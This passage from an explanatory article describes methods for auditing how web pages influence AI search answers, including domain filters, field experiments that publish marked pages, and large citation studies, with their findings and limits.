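| Method | What the auditor changes | What the results reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Domain filter | Which websites the search may return | The loss of a website, plus the effect of whatever replaces it |
| Field experiment | A page on the public web | The page's effect on everything from the search index to the answer |
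| Citation statistics | Nothing | Which kinds of pages receive more citations |

If the product's underlying model is available without search, an auditor can also put saved pages into its context and remove them one by one. This gives the auditor full control over the pages the model sees, but the results describe the model and not the product, which has its own instructions and search system.

### Blocking a website

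OpenAI supports domain filters in its current search tool but not in the older preview version. Anthropic accepts a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in the same request. To test whether the town's history page influences the answer, an auditor could ask the Harnwick question 20 times with the town's website blocked and 20 times without the filter, and compare how often the answer is 1932.

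A filter usually removes more than one page. In Anthropic's tool, a domain includes its subdomains, so blocking the town's website might also block the town museum's site. The auditor can narrow the test by giving a domain followed by a path, such as one section of a site.

The search may then return other pages in place of the blocked ones, and the model may search again. The test therefore shows what the product would do if the website were unavailable.

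Filters may also fail. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests (*Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*). The report is unconfirmed, but auditors should check the list of sources for every run. If 6% of the blocked runs still had full access to the website, a true effect of 0.50 would be measured as 0.47.

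### Publishing a page and watching the answers

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a field experiment on ten AI search products. They invented a concept, checked that the products gave no information about it, and published articles about it on public websites, using distinctive phrases and numbers as markers. Then they asked the products about the concept every day.

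Eight of the ten products cited the articles within seven days. From the day each of these eight first cited an article, 129 of their 205 answers (63%) cited one and 66 (32%) contained a marker. One product cited the articles in 13 of 35 answers, but none of its answers contained a marker.

The markers were new and hard to guess, so finding them in an answer is good evidence of influence, and stronger evidence than a citation alone. The marker rate probably understates the influence, since an answer could describe the invented concept correctly without using any of the chosen phrases.

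The rates are likely to be much higher for an invented concept than for ordinary subjects, where the new page competes with existing ones. In the same experiment, only three products cited articles that took a position on an existing debate. Even after the first citation, 19% of those products' answers cited an article and 3.5% contained a marker. The researchers note that the subjects also differed in other ways, so competition may not explain the whole difference.

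The researchers deleted the articles after eleven days and kept questioning the products for four more days. Some products still cited the articles, probably from stored copies. Deleting a page from the web is therefore a poor substitute for removing it from the model's context, at least for the first few days.

For a page about an existing subject, the experiment also needs a comparison group. In *User First Intelligence* (2026), the publisher created a page for each of 372 geographic codes. Because this left no codes without pages for comparison, the paper makes no claim about whether publishing had any effect.

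Suppose instead that a publisher randomly chooses 20 of 40 similar pages and adds a new detail to each. The share of answers citing the changed pages rises from 20% to 32%, and the share citing the unchanged pages rises from 21% to 29%. The estimated effect of the edit is 12 − 8 = 4 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the changed pages alone would have put it at 12.

Field experiments affect real readers, so the edits should not mislead them. Instead of changing 1932 to 1935 on its public website, the town could add a true detail that nobody has published, such as the number of lamps on the bridge, and check whether answers include it. Liu, Hong and colleagues avoided subjects such as health, finance and politics, deleted their own articles afterward, and informed all ten companies.

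### Why millions of citations don't measure influence

For *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), Moore and Dunne collected about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini over six months, and studied some 10,000 of the cited pages. Both work at Discovered Labs, a company that tracks its clients' visibility in AI answers. The data came from the company's own platform, with questions its analysts wrote for 19 business software companies. The company hasn't released the data, so nobody else can check the results.

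The page feature that best predicted citations was how many words a page shared with the questions written for that company. Among pages on the same website, one standard deviation more overlap went with about 30% more citations. Features that consultants often recommend, such as fast loading, had little or no association with citations once Moore and Dunne compared pages within a website. *What Drives AI Citations?* found the same pattern in a different market. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions had 18.1% more citations across websites but 3.4% fewer within websites, and the within-website difference could be due to chance.

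Comparing pages within a website rules out many alternative explanations, but pages that share more words with the questions may also be better written or more up to date. Moore and Dunne acknowledge that their result doesn't show that adding words from the questions to a page would bring it more citations. The relationships from earlier months explained only 1.8% of the variation between pages in April 2026 citations. The paper gives two different figures, 0.388 and 0.450, for the share of variation that the full set of features explains.

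Even a perfect explanation of citation counts wouldn't measure influence. Moore and Dunne included only pages with at least two citations, so their sample excludes any page that shaped answers without being cited. A page with 500 citations may have appeared under 500 answers that the models would have given without it.

Experiments by Selvam and Ghosh show that a correlation can mislead even when citation itself is the outcome of interest. Their agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of the search results, compared with 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. But when Selvam and Ghosh swapped two documents that supported the same fact, the higher position raised the citation rate by only 7.9 percentage points, and by 0.0 points in a separate confirmation test. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover different documents and a swap doesn't always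 move a document four places. Still, much of the 42-point gap probably exists because search engines put better pages first.

*What Drives AI Citations?* also found that in 46% of the cases where ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question hadn't named, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand. The paper attributes this to the model's memory, and models do seem more likely to mention brands they would recommend without a search. But in the paper's replays, the search returned 26 pages per question on average and the model cited only three, so some of the names could have come from pages it read but didn't cite.
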